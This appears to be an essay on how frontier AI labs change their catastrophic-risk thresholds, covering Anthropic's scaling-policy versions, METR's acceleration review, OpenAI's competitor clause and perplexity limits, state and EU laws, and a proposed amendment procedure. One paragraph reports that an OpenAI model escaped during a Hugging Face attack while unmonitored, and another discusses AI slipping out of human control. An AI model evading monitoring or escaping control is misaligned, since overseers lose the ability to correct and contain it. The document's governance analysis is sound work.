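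The disagreement over pausing alone depends on how other people would react. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads, 4% if a careless rival does, and 0.5% if everyone slows down. If pausing alone gives the rival the lead, it reduces the risk only when the chance of persuading the others to stop as well is above 57%. If the rival is only slightly more careless, with a 2.5% risk, the chance only has to be above 25%. Anthropic's critics think a leading company that stopped and explained why would have an enormous effect on politicians, and that political will partly depends on what such companies tell the public. Anthropic treats political will more as a fact to work around. Nobody has tested this, and Anthropic has large commercial reasons to prefer its own estimate.

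#### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy and then warmed to it. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a company that launches a model after publicly reporting that the risk is too high would face much less of a scandal than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will drop their own promises without adding any transparency.

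But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they compare the new policy with the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause. Using the clause would have given it a reason to argue that each model's marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow.

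They also say Anthropic could easily have done more. For example, it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. They add that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. The company also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic itself considered the report significantly redacted. Version 3.2 improved on this two months later by letting the trustees request a review and approve the reviewers.

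Their comparison is fair, but it leaves out the policy that most critics wanted, which would have kept the pause and let an outside body decide when it applied. Anthropic could reply that no established organisation was ready to do this. METR's work with the company later in the year suggests that this is becoming less true.

### The threshold Anthropic then said it had met

Version 3.0 redefined the research threshold as AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve, not just doubling researchers' productivity. The distinction matters because progress also depends on computing power. If both contributed equally, with progress growing as the square root of each, doubling productivity alone would speed up progress by only 41%, and reaching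 the threshold would take a fourfold rise in productivity. Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant, but anyone who had thought doubling productivity was enough would now see the threshold as much harder to reach.

Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

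Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that worried METR. That is a good reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one to withhold the overall speed, which the threshold measures.

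METR published on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in an amended prospectus for its stock market flotation, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that the determination reflected "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The previous version of the prospectus had said only that Anthropic might imminently meet the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the system card and the amended prospectus can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

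This gives some support to Karnofsky's incentive argument. When no pause was required, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been crossed before it was sure that any existing model had crossed it, which gave the public earlier warning. But METR's presence may have influenced the declaration as much, or US securities law, which makes a company liable for materially false statements in a prospectus. The declaration also required little of Anthropic, because under version 3.0 a company at this threshold has to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which Anthropic had already set for itself.

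### OpenAI's competitor clause and its rewrite

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

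These conditions are stricter than they look. The clause allows an adjustment when a rival's model already gives attackers everything they need, because OpenAI's model may then add little risk. It forbids an adjustment that would add risk, as one probably would if OpenAI's model were more capable. One weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. The clause applies only after a rival releases a model, whereas Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was merely on track to reach a threshold. Outsiders can check a release, but a rival's progress in the laboratory is mostly rumour, and a company that wants to loosen its safeguards can usually find a rumour to justify doing so.

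On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the whole framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. One gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack was that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company's September guidelines, added that a framework to codify those practices was in preparation.

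OpenAI announced the rewrite while it was deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which is about the worst time to change the definition of that level. It did not use the rewrite to avoid a Critical rating, because it went on to rate Astra as Critical under the existing wording. The new monitoring rule was stricter than the old framework, and there was no reason to delay it. An amendment procedure has to treat loosening and tightening differently, because a ban on all changes during a launch would have stopped OpenAI from adding protection when it most needed it.

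### A threshold for every company

If one company can't pause alone, the remedy is a threshold that applies to every company. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on development that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The milestone he suggested was a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

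OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, gave the idea a broader purpose. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could move as safety techniques improve. As InfoCom reports, they argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They also say that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without penalising cautious companies, and they cite OpenAI's pause in training, which it made without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. Anthropic made a similar argument for version 3.0, but OpenAI uses it to ask for a shared limit.

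Pachocki would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is usually reported as its logarithm. Lower values mean better prediction. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
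| About 0.76 | A model that began to resolve open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.7 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

A single number is less open to dispute than a described ability, because people can argue about whether a model could replace a junior researcher but not about whether 0.69 is below 0.7. Such a limit could also cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

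The number has to mean the same thing for every developer, though. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens (the short pieces that a model reads and predicts) than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 units. If the first divides it into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,600, their errors per token are 0.8 and about 0.63, so only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.7. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of letters instead, but they would still have to test on the same text and keep that text out of everyone's training data.

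A shared limit would also need someone to decide when the industry had reached the milestone that lets companies go past it. If the developers decide, the same incentive that discourages them from declaring that they have crossed the limit would encourage them to declare success at monitoring. The first limit is the easy part to agree on, because every developer can accept a limit it hasn't reached. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. In September OpenAI had also asked the United States to lead work on international standards for frontier AI, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release.

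### What binds from outside

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and it must regularly send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the state. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

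The law makes a voluntary threshold enforceable in court, but the company still chooses the threshold. The company can also change it and wait up to a month to give its reasons, by which time the model might already have launched. A fine of $1 million is small for a company preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

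Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise, including a threshold, that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice must define acceptable risk in advance. If they change their frameworks, they must record how and why, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching their duties under the AI Act, a far larger potential penalty than California's. But the Code, too, requires an explanation around the time of a change, not advance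 warning.

The companies' main promise at the federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that it relies on self-regulation. Courts can't enforce it, but a company that openly ignored it would risk its standing with the government.

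### A procedure for amending a threshold

These laws mostly ensure that outsiders learn about a change. A developer that wants its thresholds to stay fixed during a launch has to add the delay itself. Alder could adopt the following procedure.

1. **Notice.** Alder publishes the proposed wording beside the old wording at least 90 days before a looser threshold takes effect. A stricter one takes effect at once. Weaker safeguards, longer testing intervals and easier tests count as loosening too.
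2. **Reasons.** It states what it has learned since it set the old threshold, and gives the results of its last three models under both versions. If the new version would have reversed any verdict, it says so.
3. **No change during a launch.** The old threshold applies to every model whose training began before the notice.
4. **Outside review.** A reviewer with no stake in the launch sees the unredacted evidence and publishes an opinion. If the reviewer objects, only the board can approve the change, and it has to answer in writing.
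5. **Broken tests.** If a test turns out to be invalid, Alder treats the model as having reached the threshold until it has a replacement.
6. **Competitors.** If Alder wants to relax a safeguard because of a rival, it names the released model, has the reviewer confirm what that model can do, and tells the government. The exception lapses after six months unless Alder repeats the process.

The third step ties the threshold to a model instead of a calendar period because large developers now launch so often that some launch is nearly always under way. A ban on changes "during a launch" would therefore forbid all amendments or have no effect. The fifth step covers leaked or mistaken tests, which make rigid rules seem unreasonable. Alder can stop using a bad test immediately, but it can't treat the loss of the test as a reason to launch.

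Much of this already exists, though different developers have different parts of it. Anthropic archives its old wording, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the research and biological thresholds since the previous report, so readers see the new definitions alongside the results. OpenAI's competitor clause requires a public announcement. The main thing missing is a delay before a looser rule applies.

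A delay will sometimes hold back a harmless model. If this happens in one in five launches and Alder loses 10 each time, it loses an average of 2 per launch. A company that thinks this loss is too high can shorten the notice period or set a less cautious threshold initially. It should make that choice before it knows which models will be delayed.

After several years, outsiders could also count how many amendments loosened a threshold and how many tightened one. If honest corrections were equally likely to do either, there would be only about a 5% chance that eight or more of ten amendments loosened it. A run of loosening doesn't prove bad faith, because the early thresholds may have been too strict, but the company ought to be able to show that they were.

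Alder could still repeal the whole procedure the night before a launch. It can make that harder by putting the procedure into the framework that California requires it to follow and stating that any change to the procedure also requires 90 days' notice. If it then skipped the notice, it would arguably breach the framework then in force, and the attorney general could take it to court.
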